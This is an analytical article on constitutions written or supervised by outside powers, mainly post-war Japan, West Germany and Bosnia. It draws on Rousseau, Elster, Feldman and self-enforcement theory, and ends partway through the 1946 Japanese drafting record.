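# Constitutions drafted or supervised by occupying and outside powers

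## What an outside power's constitution is, and three examples

A constitution is the founding law of a state. It sets up the offices of government, sets out how people come to hold them, and lists rights that officials have to respect. A country's own politicians usually write it, but in some countries a foreign power has done all or much of the work. American officials wrote the draft of Japan's constitution in 1946, the Western Allies set the terms for West Germany's in 1948–49, and American-led mediators brokered Bosnia and Herzegovina's at peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, in 1995. The term "outside drafter" means a foreign government, army or mediator that writes a constitution's text or sets binding limits on it.

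The usual complaint against outside drafters is that a people should write its own laws. Another question is whether outsiders are less self-interested than local drafters, who have positions to protect. A foreigner may be free of that temptation, or may have other interests.

### Why it matters who drafts

United Nations guidance from 2020 defines a constitution partly by its effect on how a country shares out power and resources. Saunders (2023), in *Constitution-Making as a Technique of International Law*, finds the same view across international institutions, which treat constitutions as a means of distributing power and wealth. An electoral rule can suit a large party, a veto can protect a region, and a property clause can shield landowners. The people who draft such clauses generally expect to live under them, and they already know which party, region or class they belong to. "Local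 self-interest" means the advantage that people already powerful in a country seek from its new rules.

Japan is a clear example. After the surrender of 1945, the cabinet put Joji Matsumoto in charge of constitutional reform. He was a professor of commercial law with close ties to the *zaibatsu*, the conglomerates that had dominated the pre-war economy. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton write in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* that his draft was a minor revision of the existing constitution and left sovereignty with the emperor. Matsumoto may well have believed in the old order on its merits, but his draft would also have left the people at the top of it in roughly the same position.

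A foreign official will not stand for election or pay taxes under the new rules, so this temptation is weaker. But foreign governments may want a reliable ally, a military base or a quick withdrawal. Russia, the United States and France have produced more constitutions under occupation than any other powers. All three professed a belief in self-determination, but Elkins and colleagues write that no superpower wants its client states to be independent on certain questions.

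A constitution divides power and also defines what counts as breaking the rules. If citizens and politicians agree on that definition, many of them can resist a breach at once, where a single objector would fail. There is normally no higher authority to enforce a state's constitution, so it lasts only if the people it binds uphold it. A "self-enforcing constitution" is one that every powerful group prefers to obey, so it needs no outside force. A foreign army can enforce terms that some powerful groups would otherwise disobey, at least until it leaves.

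### Four degrees of outside control

Elkins and colleagues suggest that outside influence runs along a continuous scale, from total imposition to something more moderate. Saunders distinguishes between advice, requirements and direct administration. Four degrees of influence are enough to sort most cases.

At the top of the scale, the outside power writes the text. In Japan, the Government Section of General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters (GHQ) wrote a complete draft and gave it to the Japanese cabinet as the basis of the new constitution. The cabinet could argue over clauses but had to justify every departure from the American text.

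Germans wrote West Germany's constitution, but the Allies set limits on it and kept the right to approve it. A constitution is "supervised" in this way when local people draft it under conditions that an outside power sets, and the outside power must approve the result. This kind of control is harder to see in the finished document, because drafters may never propose what they know the supervisor will reject.

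An outside power can also broker a constitution, as in Bosnia. The mediator carries proposals between parties who are at war or have only just stopped fighting. Each party can in principle refuse, but the mediator often chooses which proposals they consider and can attach threats and rewards to their answers.

An adviser has the least control, because nobody is bound to follow the advice. The United Nations now routinely advises on constitutions. Its 2020 guidance describes help with drafting and implementing a constitution, and Saunders reports that it leaves the main work of coordination to national actors. The UN can also recommend academics and practitioners from a wide network to a country working on a constitution. Someone who only advises is not an outside drafter in the sense given above.

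Real cases can move between these degrees. In Sudan, outside governments and organisations were heavily involved in the peace negotiations on which the constitution rested, but had little direct part in the constitutional bargain that followed. An "imposed constitution" is one whose main terms local people could not refuse, whoever wrote it. A national assembly may write every word and still have had no choice about the main terms, and local negotiators may win real changes to a foreign draft. Elkins and colleagues call the Japanese case collusion more than imposition, partly because the cabinet and the Americans both wanted the draft to pass for Japanese work.

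An outside authority can also keep some powers for itself after the constitution takes effect, and these are called "reserved powers". The Allies told the West Germans in advance which powers they would keep, in an Occupation Statute. Bosnia still has a foreign official who can impose laws.

### Japan, West Germany and Bosnia in outline

**Japan.** Under the Meiji Constitution of 1889 the emperor was sovereign, and from 1945 a Japanese cabinet governed under MacArthur's authority. In October 1945 MacArthur told the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, to undertake full constitutional reform. A newspaper published a draft from Matsumoto's committee on 1 February 1946. According to the National Diet Library's chronology, MacArthur ordered his own draft on 3 February and approved it on the 12th. His officials gave it to the Japanese government on the 13th, and the cabinet decided to accept it on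 the 22nd. Four days later the Far Eastern Commission, an Allied body of eleven countries that claimed a say over the reform, held its first meeting. Japanese officials reworked the draft with MacArthur's headquarters in early March, voters elected a new House of Representatives on 10 April, and both houses of parliament then passed the text under the old constitution's amendment procedure. The emperor promulgated it on 3 November 1946. It took effect in May 1947, and the occupation ended in 1952. The constitution is still in force and reached its eightieth anniversary without amendment, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

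**West Germany.** American, British and French military governors ruled the three western zones, and elected German politicians ran the states (*Länder*) within them. On 1 July 1948 the governors gave the state premiers the Frankfurt Documents, which called for a convention to draft a constitution. According to the Library of Congress's Country Studies volume on Germany, the premiers feared that a full constitution would seal the division of the country, so they called the document a "Basic Law" and negotiated ratification by the state parliaments instead of the referendum the Allies had suggested. A convention met at Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria that August. The Parliamentary Council, made up of 65 delegates from the state parliaments and chaired by Konrad Adenauer, then worked in Bonn from the autumn and passed the final text on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. The military governors approved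 it, as did every state parliament except Bavaria's, which thought the central government too strong. It was promulgated on 23 May. Article 146 provided for the Basic Law's replacement once all Germans were free to decide their future, but it stayed in force after reunification in 1990 and is still Germany's constitution. Parliament has amended it many times, and members still propose changes. The Bundestag's *Grüne* (2026) reports a motion from the Greens to add climate adaptation and nature protection.

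**Bosnia and Herzegovina.** When the war of 1992–1995 ended, a government led by Bosniaks, the mainly Muslim people of Bosnia, sat in Sarajevo, while Croat and Serb forces held territory of their own. The Dayton negotiations produced a peace agreement in November 1995, and the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia signed it in Paris on 14 December. The constitution is the agreement's fourth annex, and Bosnians never voted on it in a referendum. It creates a weak central government and divides the state into two "Entities", the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where mainly Bosniaks and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs. It also shares out offices and vetoes among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as the three "constituent peoples". An international official, the High Representative, oversees the civilian side of the agreement and since December 1997 has had the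 "Bonn powers" to impose legislation and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). Christian Schmidt announced his resignation from the post in May 2026, and the governments that supervise the agreement could not agree on a successor. Louis Crishock, the acting High Representative, has promised to stay until they choose someone (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). The constitution remains in force, and new members of the three-person Presidency took office under it after the elections of 4 October 2026.

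### Occupation, colonial rule and United Nations administration

A territory is under occupation when a hostile army actually controls it. Elkins and colleagues define an "occupation constitution" as one that a country adopts during a foreign occupation or within three years after it ends. They include the three years because an occupier's influence can outlast its troops.

They call a country occupied, rather than colonized, if it was already an independent state when the foreign army came. For most of history, conquerors either annexed land or took it as a colony, and international law made seizing territory by force illegal only in 1945. The distinction is useful for studying constitutions because an occupied state has institutions from before the occupation, so scholars can ask what the occupier changed.

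United Nations administration looks much like occupation to the people living under it. The organisation governed Cambodia in 1992–93 and East Timor from 1999 to 2002, and in both places foreigners held the core functions of government. Elkins and colleagues concede that these missions meet their basic definition, but leave them out because they were multilateral. That seems sensible if the aim is to trace a national interest in a constitution's text, since this is even harder with an organisation of many governments than with a single occupier.

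The three main cases fit these categories unevenly. Japan's constitution is a clear example of an occupation constitution. West Germany's Basic Law meets the definition as worded, but Elkins and colleagues leave it off their list. They give no reason, but they exclude occupations that cover only part of a country, and the western zones were only part of Germany. Bosnia's constitution is also missing, because it was negotiated and the High Representative answers to a council of governments. Any average drawn from the list therefore includes only Japan among the three.

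### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

The question about interests is too broad to put to a drafting record as it stands. It breaks into three narrower ones:

- What did local power-holders want from the new constitution, and what did they lose?
- What did the outside power want, and what did it get?
- What did the outsiders misjudge, and what did local people correct?

Misjudgement needs a separate question because a drafter with no stake in the outcome can still write a bad rule out of ignorance. A change that local people force on the text may repair such a rule or may only protect somebody's position. The West German premiers' refusal of a referendum could be either kind of change. A popular vote might have made a provisional document look permanent, which they had reason to avoid, but their alternative also left the decision with the state parliaments, where their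 own parties sat. On the second question, a gain for the outside power does not show that the country lost, since both may have wanted the same thing.

Drafting records come closest to answering all three, because they can show who proposed a clause and who fought it. They need careful reading, though, since the people involved may have concealed who wrote what. In Japan both sides hid the American authorship at the time, and it became known only some years later. Theory can predict what a drafter with given interests would write, but only the record can establish what those interests were. Court judgments are more precise but much narrower. A court can find that a particular clause violates a particular right, but only if somebody has brought the case.

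Statistical comparisons show how long occupation constitutions last and how closely they resemble the occupier's own. They are less useful for identifying causes, because occupied countries differ from others in more than who drafted their laws. Many, for example, have just lost a war. Experiments can isolate the effect of an outside rule-maker by varying who makes the rules and holding the rest constant, but the stakes are usually small and the participants are usually strangers. Opinion surveys measure whether people accept a constitution today, but after several decades their acceptance may reflect habit more than anything the drafters did.

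A long life does not prove that a constitution is fair, because even an unfair one survives when nobody who dislikes it has both the means and the incentive to replace it. In Japan, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and then a national referendum. Japan Today's *Takaichi keen on early constitutional amendment* attributes the unchanged text to that hurdle and to a divided public. Force can also keep a constitution in place. Elkins and colleagues count forty years each for the constitutions that Hungary adopted in 1949 and Poland in 1952, both under Soviet occupation. Bosnia's constitution has lasted more than thirty years, and tportal's *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje* reports that in 2026 the High Representative's office was still calling for constitutional reform to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

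## Theory: would an outsider write fairer rules, and would they last?

Nearly two centuries before the occupation of Japan, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the classic argument for having an outsider write a country's rules. It appears in *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter that the Standard Ebooks edition titles *The Legislator*. Writers in English usually call his designer of institutions the Lawgiver.

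Rousseau wrote that finding the best rules for a nation would require an intelligence that understood human nature and all its passions but shared neither. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to work for ours and to wait until the next century for the credit. He concluded that "It would take gods to give men laws."

Foreigners were the nearest human substitute. According to Rousseau, most Greek towns had foreigners write their laws, many Italian republics copied the practice, and Geneva did too and benefited from it. He doesn't name the Greek towns or say how their laws turned out, so his remark is better evidence that the idea was familiar than that it worked. His other example, Lycurgus of Sparta, was a local ruler who gave up the throne before writing his country's laws.

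Rousseau argued that the Lawgiver should not also command people, because the laws would then serve the Lawgiver's passions and make old injustices permanent. The Lawgiver also cannot enact laws, since that takes a free vote of the people. Even the decemvirs, the ten-man commission that wrote laws for early Rome, told the Romans that no proposal could pass without the people's consent. An occupying general already commands people, so he does not meet Rousseau's condition. Rousseau's foreigner is more like an adviser whom nobody has to obey.

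Rousseau saw that the Lawgiver, as only an adviser, would be weak. People who have never lived under good laws judge each proposal by their private interest, so argument will not persuade them, and the Lawgiver may not use force. He thought this was why founders had always claimed to speak for the gods. An occupier doesn't need to claim divine authority because it has an army, but Rousseau did not want the Lawgiver to command one.

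### Interest, passion and reason

Rousseau says little about which private aims would spoil the work. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the social scientist Jon Elster divides drafters' motives into interest, passion and reason. He takes most of his examples from America and France in the 1780s and from eastern Europe after 1989.

Personal interest is the crudest motive, and Elster thinks it usually matters least. In 1992 Czech deputies gave themselves immunity from criminal prosecution on any matter unless parliament agreed, which in effect freed them from traffic penalties. Group interest explains much more. Large parties tend to favour majority voting in single-member districts, small parties want proportional representation, and a party with a strong presidential candidate wants a strong presidency. Elster also identifies institutional interest, which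 leads a body that helps write a constitution to give itself a large role in it. The east European assemblies that wrote the new constitutions also sat as ordinary parliaments, and outside Poland they left the president weak. But institutional interest cannot explain why they also created strong constitutional courts, which had no representatives among the drafters.

Passion can be a sudden impulse or a standing prejudice. A constitution is supposed to protect minorities from the prejudices of the majority, but the drafters usually share those prejudices. In Bulgaria in 1990–91, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. Elster adds in a footnote that drafters can overcome a standing passion if they work under foreign supervision, or if a small and enlightened minority writes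 the constitution. Romania's first draft also had illiberal provisions, which the drafters removed after strong pressure from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. The Romanian case is probably the best support for outsiders in Elster's essay, but it involved outside pressure on a local draft, from an organisation that had no troops in the country.

Reason, in Elster's sense, is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. Local drafters sometimes show it. In France, Robespierre persuaded his fellow delegates to bar themselves from the first ordinary legislature, so that none of them would be designing a body he might soon join. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Vaclav Havel and his advisers wrote the law for electing the constituent assembly. Majority voting would have let their movement, Civil Forum, sweep the elections,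 and Havel preferred that system on other grounds. They still chose proportional representation because they wanted every political tendency in the first parliament, including the Communists. So a country's own drafters may have some of the Lawgiver's detachment, either because they are unusual people or because a rule like Robespierre's binds them.

Drafters' motives are hard to infer from their public statements. Large parties defend majority voting as a source of stable government, and small parties defend proportional representation on democratic grounds. A foreign government has just as much reason to say it is acting for the occupied country's good. Elster also warns against treating every impartial argument as a disguise for self-interest, because nobody would gain by appealing to the public good if nobody cared about it.

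Other scholars have doubted the scheme itself. Seidman (2009), in *Comments on Elster*, asks whether anyone can keep interest, passion and reason apart. *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting* (2008) argues that writers use the terms in increasingly slippery ways, and that most of them accept bargaining only grudgingly. Elster says in a later chapter (*Design Processes*) that his argument has moved on from these earlier discussions, which implied that reason should guide the process and that designers should keep other motives out as far as possible. This doubt is serious for outside drafters. An American official in Tokyo could believe both that democracy was good for the Japanese and that a democratic Japan would be safer for the United States, and might not have been able to say which belief was the real motive.

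Elster's account covers the constraints on drafters as well as their motives. He calls a constraint "upstream" if the people who convene the drafters impose it before work begins, and "downstream" if it comes from whoever must ratify the result. The American framers of 1787 could not ignore the interests of the states, since the states had to ratify. In France the king claimed a veto over the new constitution, and was certain to use it unless the constitution also gave him a veto over legislation. In West Germany the Allies could impose both kinds of constraint, since they called for the assembly and reserved the right to approve its text.

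In Elster's three cases the assembly mostly prevailed over its creators. The Continental Congress asked the Philadelphia convention to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to state conventions rather than state legislatures, and let nine states ratify it, though their instructions required all of them. Elster finds this unsurprising, because a country calls an assembly when the old regime has failed, and the assembly then has little reason to obey that regime. An occupying army is harder to ignore than a discredited congress, though the West Germans still resisted some of their instructions. Downstream constraints can also bind the outsider, since a foreign drafter who needs a local vote to pass the text has to offer something to the people voting.

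### No local stake, no aims, and knowledge of the country

Advocates of a foreign drafter tend to conflate three properties of Rousseau's imaginary intelligence: it has no stake in the country's internal quarrels, it has no aims of its own, and it knows the country. A foreign government may well have no stake in those quarrels, but it could still have aims of its own or understand the country poorly.

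Suppose a country has a small group of rulers and a larger group of everyone else, and we can put a number on what each group gets from a constitution. The rulers would choose a rule that gives them 10 and everyone else 2. A neutral rule would give 6 to each group. The outsider has no friends or relatives in either group and would reject the rulers' rule as unfair. But it can also write a rule that gives the rulers 5, everyone else 4, and itself 3. The 3 might be a military base, a trade concession or a dependable vote at the United Nations. The last row of the table shows a rule that was meant to be neutral but went wrong.

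| Rule | Rulers | Everyone else | Outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rulers' own rule | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral rule | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The outsider's rule | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral rule, badly designed | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An outsider that cares about its own payoff picks the rule that gives it 3. Compared with the rule the rulers would have written, everyone else gets 4 instead of 2, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 to 1. Compared with the neutral rule, both groups lose, and the country's total is 9 instead of 12. Defenders of outside drafting will make the first comparison and critics the second. Which comparison is relevant depends on what local people would have written on their own. If the rulers could have dictated the text, the realistic alternative was 10 for them and 2 for everyone else. If they had needed other people's votes to pass it, the alternative may have been close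 to 6 for each group, in which case the outsider made things worse.

The outsider can gain without the local population losing. A government that mainly wants a peaceful neighbour might get its 3 from the neutral rule, and then it has no reason to write anything else. Elster reports that the Allies wanted the states to hold most of the power in West Germany because they feared that a strong federal government might lead to another authoritarian regime. Many Germans had reason to fear the same thing. Interests of this kind do not threaten the quality of the rules, so it is worth asking what any outside power wanted and whether the local population wanted it too.

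In the table's last row, the outsider has no aims of its own and means to be fair, but it misjudges the country. It might set up elections where landlords control how their tenants vote, for example. Everyone else then gets 1, less than they would get under the rulers' selfish rule. A well-meaning drafter who doesn't understand the country can therefore do more damage than a competent one who takes a share for itself.

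The three properties also work against one another. People usually learn how a country works by living in it, doing business there and making friends, which also gives them a stake in it. An occupier that arrives knowing little has to ask local people for advice, and the people it can most easily ask tend to be educated, well connected and on one side of the local quarrels. Detachment is also hard for an occupier. Rousseau's Lawgiver needs nothing from the people whose happiness he works for, but a government has to justify the cost of an occupation to its own taxpayers, normally by pointing to something they get out of it.

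An outsider that starts with no stake in local quarrels can still acquire one. Elster lists foreign powers, along with police, armies and crowds, among the resources outside the assembly that drafters bring to the bargaining. At the Philadelphia convention, Gunning Bedford of Delaware, a small state, warned that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally who would treat them better. Every faction has a reason to court a foreign power that is already in the country and writing the rules.

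### Feldman on the self-interest of local elites

Noah Feldman, a law professor who advised on the process that produced Iraq's interim constitution, thinks that a constitution needs the local self-interest that supporters of outside drafting want to escape. According to Tecimer's (2017) summary in *Scholarship in “Plain English”*, Feldman's 2005 article "Imposed Constitutionalism" argues that Americans no longer simply write other countries' constitutions. Drafting still sometimes takes place under occupation, but commitment to democratic self-determination is now widespread, so the people who will live under the text have to take part. Feldman calls this newer practice "imposed liberal constitutionalism".

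He also shows that an outside power can have several sets of aims at once. Three American groups had views about Islam in Iraq's constitution. Human rights advocates on the left wanted strong international commitments, neoconservatives hoped for a secular democracy like Turkey's, and the evangelical right wanted no official role for Islam. The evangelicals once got President Bush to telephone Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation authority in Baghdad, to urge full freedom of religion and conscience. In the terms of the worked example, some of the outsider's 3 may go to political groups at home that local drafters never meet.

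Feldman thinks that pressure of this kind can defeat its own purpose. An ambitious list of rights makes local rulers promise things they are unlikely to deliver, which may weaken constitutional government in general. The counter-argument, which he calls "a lawyer's strategy", is that rulers can be made to sign and then held to their promises. This works only if the courts are willing to rule against the government, and judges in such countries are often under political pressure themselves. Once the troops have left, activists may also have no means of forcing the government to keep its word. Outside pressure can also provoke a backlash. Feldman says that when a senior American official declared that Iraq's constitution would not be Islamic, he strengthened the local politicians who wanted it to be more Islamic.

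Feldman's main claim, which he describes as perhaps his most controversial, is that constitutional practices settle into custom when the relevant elites think the practices suit their interests. In a shorter version of the argument, *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion*, Feldman (2006) reasons that outside pressure is by definition temporary, so a constitution has to rest on local self-interest to succeed. If outsiders insist on equality and nobody powerful at home wants it, equality may become a formality.

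Feldman admits that a constitution that suits the elites may leave other people out. In his account, women in Iran kept the vote after the revolution because their support had been pivotal to it, while women in Saudi Arabia had no such leverage. He expects stable constitutional regimes to move towards equality over time, and he thinks that strict imposition has produced it in only a few places. His forecast may be right, but the excluded groups would have to wait for equality without knowing how long it would take.

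*The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Japan. It argues that a democratic constitution needs wide popular support to endure, rather than the support of governing elites. The argument applies only where the people "truly hold political power". There, they will eventually change a constitution they dislike, and leaders will find it very hard to amend one the people like. The disagreement with Feldman may be smaller than it looks, because both accounts require a constitution to satisfy whoever can overturn it. Feldman was thinking mainly of places where a few groups could wreck the settlement if it did not suit them.

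### Whether the governed must own the process

Even a fair and lasting constitution can be open to the complaint that foreigners had no right to write it. Political theorists call the authority to make a constitution "constituent power", and most now hold that it belongs to the people who will live under the result. On this view, legitimacy comes from a process that the governed control, and a good text does not make up for a bad process. Rousseau agreed in part, since his Lawgiver could propose laws but not enact them.

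Cohen (2006), in *The Role of International Law in Post-Conflict Constitution-Making*, makes a legal version of this objection. The Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbid an occupier to make major changes to the territory's legal, political, economic or social institutions. This "conservation principle" rests on the idea that nobody can take over a people's sovereignty by force, so the occupier has only temporary, de facto control of the territory. Cohen argues that if constitution-making after a war is to be an exercise in self-determination, the occupier must not make sweeping changes that decide the country's political, social and economic system in advance.

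One way to leave the decision with the people is to write the constitution in stages. The parties first agree on temporary rules, voters then elect an assembly, and the assembly writes the permanent constitution. South Africa did this in the 1990s. Somebody still has to write the temporary rules, however, and such rules tend to last. West Germany's Basic Law, for example, was meant to be provisional but remained in force.

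The most direct reply from defenders of imposition is that respect for the old laws can be absurd. Cohen herself asks whether an occupier should keep the laws of a tyrannical or racist regime out of respect for the sovereign it has removed. She concedes that the old treaties need updating, but she also asks what would stop a powerful state from imposing whatever institutions it likes in the name of human rights. She suspects that many "transformative occupations" resemble indirect colonial rule. She proposes keeping the spirit of the conservation principle and writing new rules for occupiers that fit present conditions.

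If the rulers in the worked example had written the constitution alone, every drafter would have been a native of the country, but most of the population would still have had no say. *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* goes further and rejects the distinction between "imposed" and "unimposed" constitutions as false. The argument has some merit, because a majority can impose terms on a minority without foreign help. But the groups in a country normally have to keep living together under the rules they make, whereas a foreign government can leave.

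Some countries also invite outside involvement. Albert (2017), in *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?*, argues that outsiders can be central to a country's constitutional law because the country chose to give them that role, and that such cases have more to do with self-determination than with conquest. Cohen accepts much of this. She objects only to occupations without consent, and thinks foreign lawyers helped in eastern Europe and South Africa partly because local participation there was real. Albert's argument is therefore a better defence of invited advisers than of occupying armies. A defeated government that agrees to a foreign draft has consented in a sense, but it may only have chosen the least bad option it had left.

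International organisations answer the charge of imposition by appealing to "local ownership", the principle that foreign institutions should help with the process while local people make the decisions. Saunders finds that in practice the phrase has come to mean political inclusion, with more groups taking part, and that it rarely extends to the country's control over its own economy. International bodies take a close interest in how a constitution distributes wealth locally but are reluctant to discuss how the international economy limits what there is to distribute. So a process can be described as locally owned even though outsiders have already settled questions that matter a great deal to the participants.

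The remaining defence of an imposed constitution is that a people who have kept it through decades of free elections may have come to accept it as their own. This is plausible, but later acceptance can't justify the imposition when it happens, and a constitution that is very hard to amend may survive without much public support.

### Why losers obey

A foreign drafter's good intentions matter little if the constitution collapses when the troops leave. The theory of self-enforcing constitutions tries to explain when constitutions collapse and when they last. Elkins and colleagues take it mainly from the political scientists Russell Hardin and Barry Weingast. Hardin sees a constitution as an agreement among the powerful forces in a society, with no court above them to enforce it. Weingast adds that every constitution leaves some groups worse off than others, and that it will last as long as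 the losers think they do better under it than they would by gambling on a new one. The winners can also threaten it by trying to take more than the bargain gave them.

To see how this works with the numbers in the table, suppose the rulers have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight. The winner takes 10, the loser gets nothing, and each side loses 0.5 by fighting. On average a fight is worth 5.5 to the rulers (60 per cent of 10, less 0.5) and 3.5 to everyone else. Under the rulers' own rule everyone else gets only 2, so they would rather fight. Under the neutral rule each group gets 6, more than either could expect from fighting, so both obey and the rule is self-enforcing.

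The outsider's rule gives the rulers 5. While the occupying army is there, it will side with the constitution, and the rulers' chance of winning a fight falls to, say, 10 per cent. A fight is then worth only 0.5 to them, so they obey. When the army goes home, their chance returns to 60 per cent and a fight is worth 5.5, so they defect, even though neither the text nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. The rulers would have obeyed during the occupation whether or not they accepted the rule, so a quiet occupation is weak evidence that a constitution will last. The outsider's own aims can also affect whether the constitution survives. In this example the outsider took 3 for itself, and the neutral rule, which gave it nothing, would have held.

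Nelson T. Johnson, secretary-general of the Far Eastern Commission, recorded MacArthur as saying on 29 January 1946 that a constitution forced on the Japanese by bayonet would last only as long as the bayonets were there. Five days later, MacArthur ordered his staff to draft a constitution for Japan.

The result that fair rules last longest depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. If the rulers' chance of winning is 90 per cent, a fight is worth 8.5 to them and 0.5 to everyone else. The rulers would then overthrow the neutral rule, and the only rule in the table that both groups would obey is the one that gives the rulers 10 and everyone else 2. This illustrates Feldman's point about elites, since a constitution has to follow the balance of power to some extent to be self-enforcing. An outsider who wants fair rules to last in a very unequal country has to change the balance of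 power before leaving, for instance by disarming the old rulers, because a well-drafted text will not change it.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

The argument so far has treated each of the two groups as a single person. But a government that breaks the constitution faces many citizens, and each must decide whether to risk resisting. Weingast treats this as a coordination problem, because anyone who resists alone could lose their freedom or their life for nothing.

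Suppose a president cancels an election, and two groups of citizens would each lose 3 if he got away with it. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so, and resistance works only if both groups join in. If both resist, each loses 1 instead of 3, but a group that resists alone loses 4. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only for a group that puts the chance of the other joining in at more than one in three. Both groups will resist if they are confident of each other and stay at home if they are doubtful, even if they dislike the president just as much in either case.

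A written constitution can help by making each group confident, at the same moment, that the other will resist too. If everyone knows that it requires elections every four years, then a cancelled election is an obvious breach, and each group can expect the other to see it that way. Game theorists call such a shared reference point a "focal point". A president who expects united resistance may never try to cancel the election. For this to work, people have to know what is in the constitution and respect it enough to act on it.

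Elkins and colleagues expect occupation constitutions to do badly on both counts. The occupier and a few local elites usually write the text behind closed doors, so citizens do not learn about it by taking part in the debate. It may not match what people already believe about the proper limits of government, and after a lost war many of them will resent rules that are visibly foreign. In the example just given, all this makes each group less confident that the other will resist.

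Drafting in secret has some advantages. The delegates at Philadelphia also met in secret, because they feared that a man who had taken a position in public would be too vain to give it up. Elster thinks that secrecy improves discussion in this way, although it also makes hard bargaining between interests easier. Drafters may therefore produce a better text in private, but fewer people may know what is in it. The Philadelphia text went to state conventions for ratification, but an occupier in a hurry may allow very little time for that.

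A foreign guarantor also gives citizens less reason to defend the constitution themselves. If they expect an occupying army to reverse the president's decision, a group that resists loses 1 to get something it would have got anyway. So nobody resists, and people may lose the habit of resisting or never acquire it. They may also think less about what the constitution allows, since keeping watch seems to be somebody else's job. Elkins and colleagues call the result a "culture of acquiescence". Leaders who notice it become more likely to break the rules once the foreigners have gone.

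The same trouble can arise where ordinary citizens hardly matter and the constitution is a deal between a few powerful groups. They made the deal while the occupier was present. Once the occupier leaves, each group faces a different set of opponents and may find that nobody will stop it from taking more. A standing promise to come back does not necessarily help. Elkins and colleagues write that in Cuba after 1902, domestic factions refused to compromise because each hoped to bring in the United States on its side.

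These are reasons to expect a higher rate of failure, and the data are consistent with that. Elkins and colleagues found that occupation constitutions lasted about thirteen years on average, against seventeen for all constitutions. But such constitutions need not all fail. An outside drafter can leave the losers something they would not want to risk in a new negotiation. Elkins and colleagues believe this happened in Japan, where neither left nor right could reopen the text without endangering a part of it that they valued. The drafter can also deal with people who served the old regime. Unless that regime has been totally defeated, Elkins and colleagues argue, its passive supporters need both rewards and threats to bring them into the new system, because otherwise they may work to wreck it. The threats lose most of their force when the occupier leaves, so the rewards alone have to be large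 enough to keep these people in the system.

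## The drafting record: Japan, 1945–1946

Japan's old rulers had the first chance to write the new constitution. When MacArthur called for reform in October 1945, he also told Shidehara that women should have the vote, according to the National WWII Museum's *The End of World War II in Japan*. Matsumoto's committee saw little need for change. Alex Gibney's *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* (1996) reports that its members thought the Meiji Constitution was basically sound and that the militarists had abused it.

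### The Matsumoto draft

The committee's proposals survive in two versions. The Mainichi Shimbun (1946) printed a provisional draft on 1 February. Under the draft's first two articles, Japan remained a monarchy and the emperor still exercised sovereignty. But the committee had cut the article that gave him command of the army and navy, and it wanted local assemblies and occupational groups to choose the upper house.

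Matsumoto submitted the second version to GHQ a week later, under the title "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution". On several points it was more conservative than the leaked draft. It restored the armed forces. The emperor would appoint some members of a new House of Senators, and the lower house could override the Senators only by passing a bill three times in a row with two-thirds of all its members. The Privy Council, a body of advisers to the emperor, would stay. The emperor, "sacred and inviolable" under the old text, became "supreme and inviolable". Matsumoto also offered some real concessions. Ministers would answer to parliament even on military command, and the emperor would lose his power to override his subjects' rights in an emergency.

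Charles Kades, the army colonel and lawyer who led the American drafting, reviewed the Gist in GHQ's *Comments on the Document "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* (1946). His main objection was that it left sovereignty wholly with the emperor. He also noted that most rights applied only "within the limits of the law", a phrase earlier governments had used to take rights away, and that it gave foreigners in Japan no protection.

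Self-interest explains part of the committee's caution, since the emperor's advisers would have kept the Privy Council and men he favoured could have stayed in the upper house. Courtney Whitney, the brigadier general who headed GHQ's Government Section, suspected another cause. He told MacArthur that someone in the office of GHQ's Political Adviser had apparently assured Matsumoto that the Allies hardly cared about the emperor's sovereign powers (Whitney 1946, *Check Sheet, Government Section to Commander-in-Chief, dated 6 February 1946*). If so, the committee kept the old articles partly because it was misinformed about what the occupier would accept.

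Whitney had also heard that the cabinet was divided over the armed forces. Some ministers feared that any mention of them would make the Allies suspicious. Matsumoto's side held that a country without armed forces would not be independent and would not need a constitution.

The public does not seem to have shared the committee's caution. Legal scholar David Law's *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution* describes the reaction to the leaked draft as overwhelmingly negative. Whitney wrote to MacArthur the day after the leak that the draft was extremely conservative and lacked public support. According to the National Diet Library's summary, he advised that GHQ write its own draft, because it was better to steer the cabinet before it submitted a text that GHQ would have to reject.

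### Acting before the Allies could

On the day of the leak, Whitney had also sent MacArthur a legal opinion, GHQ's *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* (1946). He argued that MacArthur already had the authority to change Japan's constitution because the Allies had told him to carry out the surrender terms. Those terms required a peaceful and responsible government that the Japanese people had freely chosen.

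MacArthur's authority over constitutional reform would shrink once the Far Eastern Commission adopted a policy on the subject. Any member of the Allied Council for Japan, a four-power body in Tokyo, could then object to a constitutional order from him and have the Commission rule on it.

Whitney thought that a member of the Council could block only MacArthur's orders, not his approval of a constitution proposed by the Japanese government, although the Commission could still review that approval. So MacArthur had a legal reason to want a text that came from the cabinet, apart from any concern for Japanese feelings.

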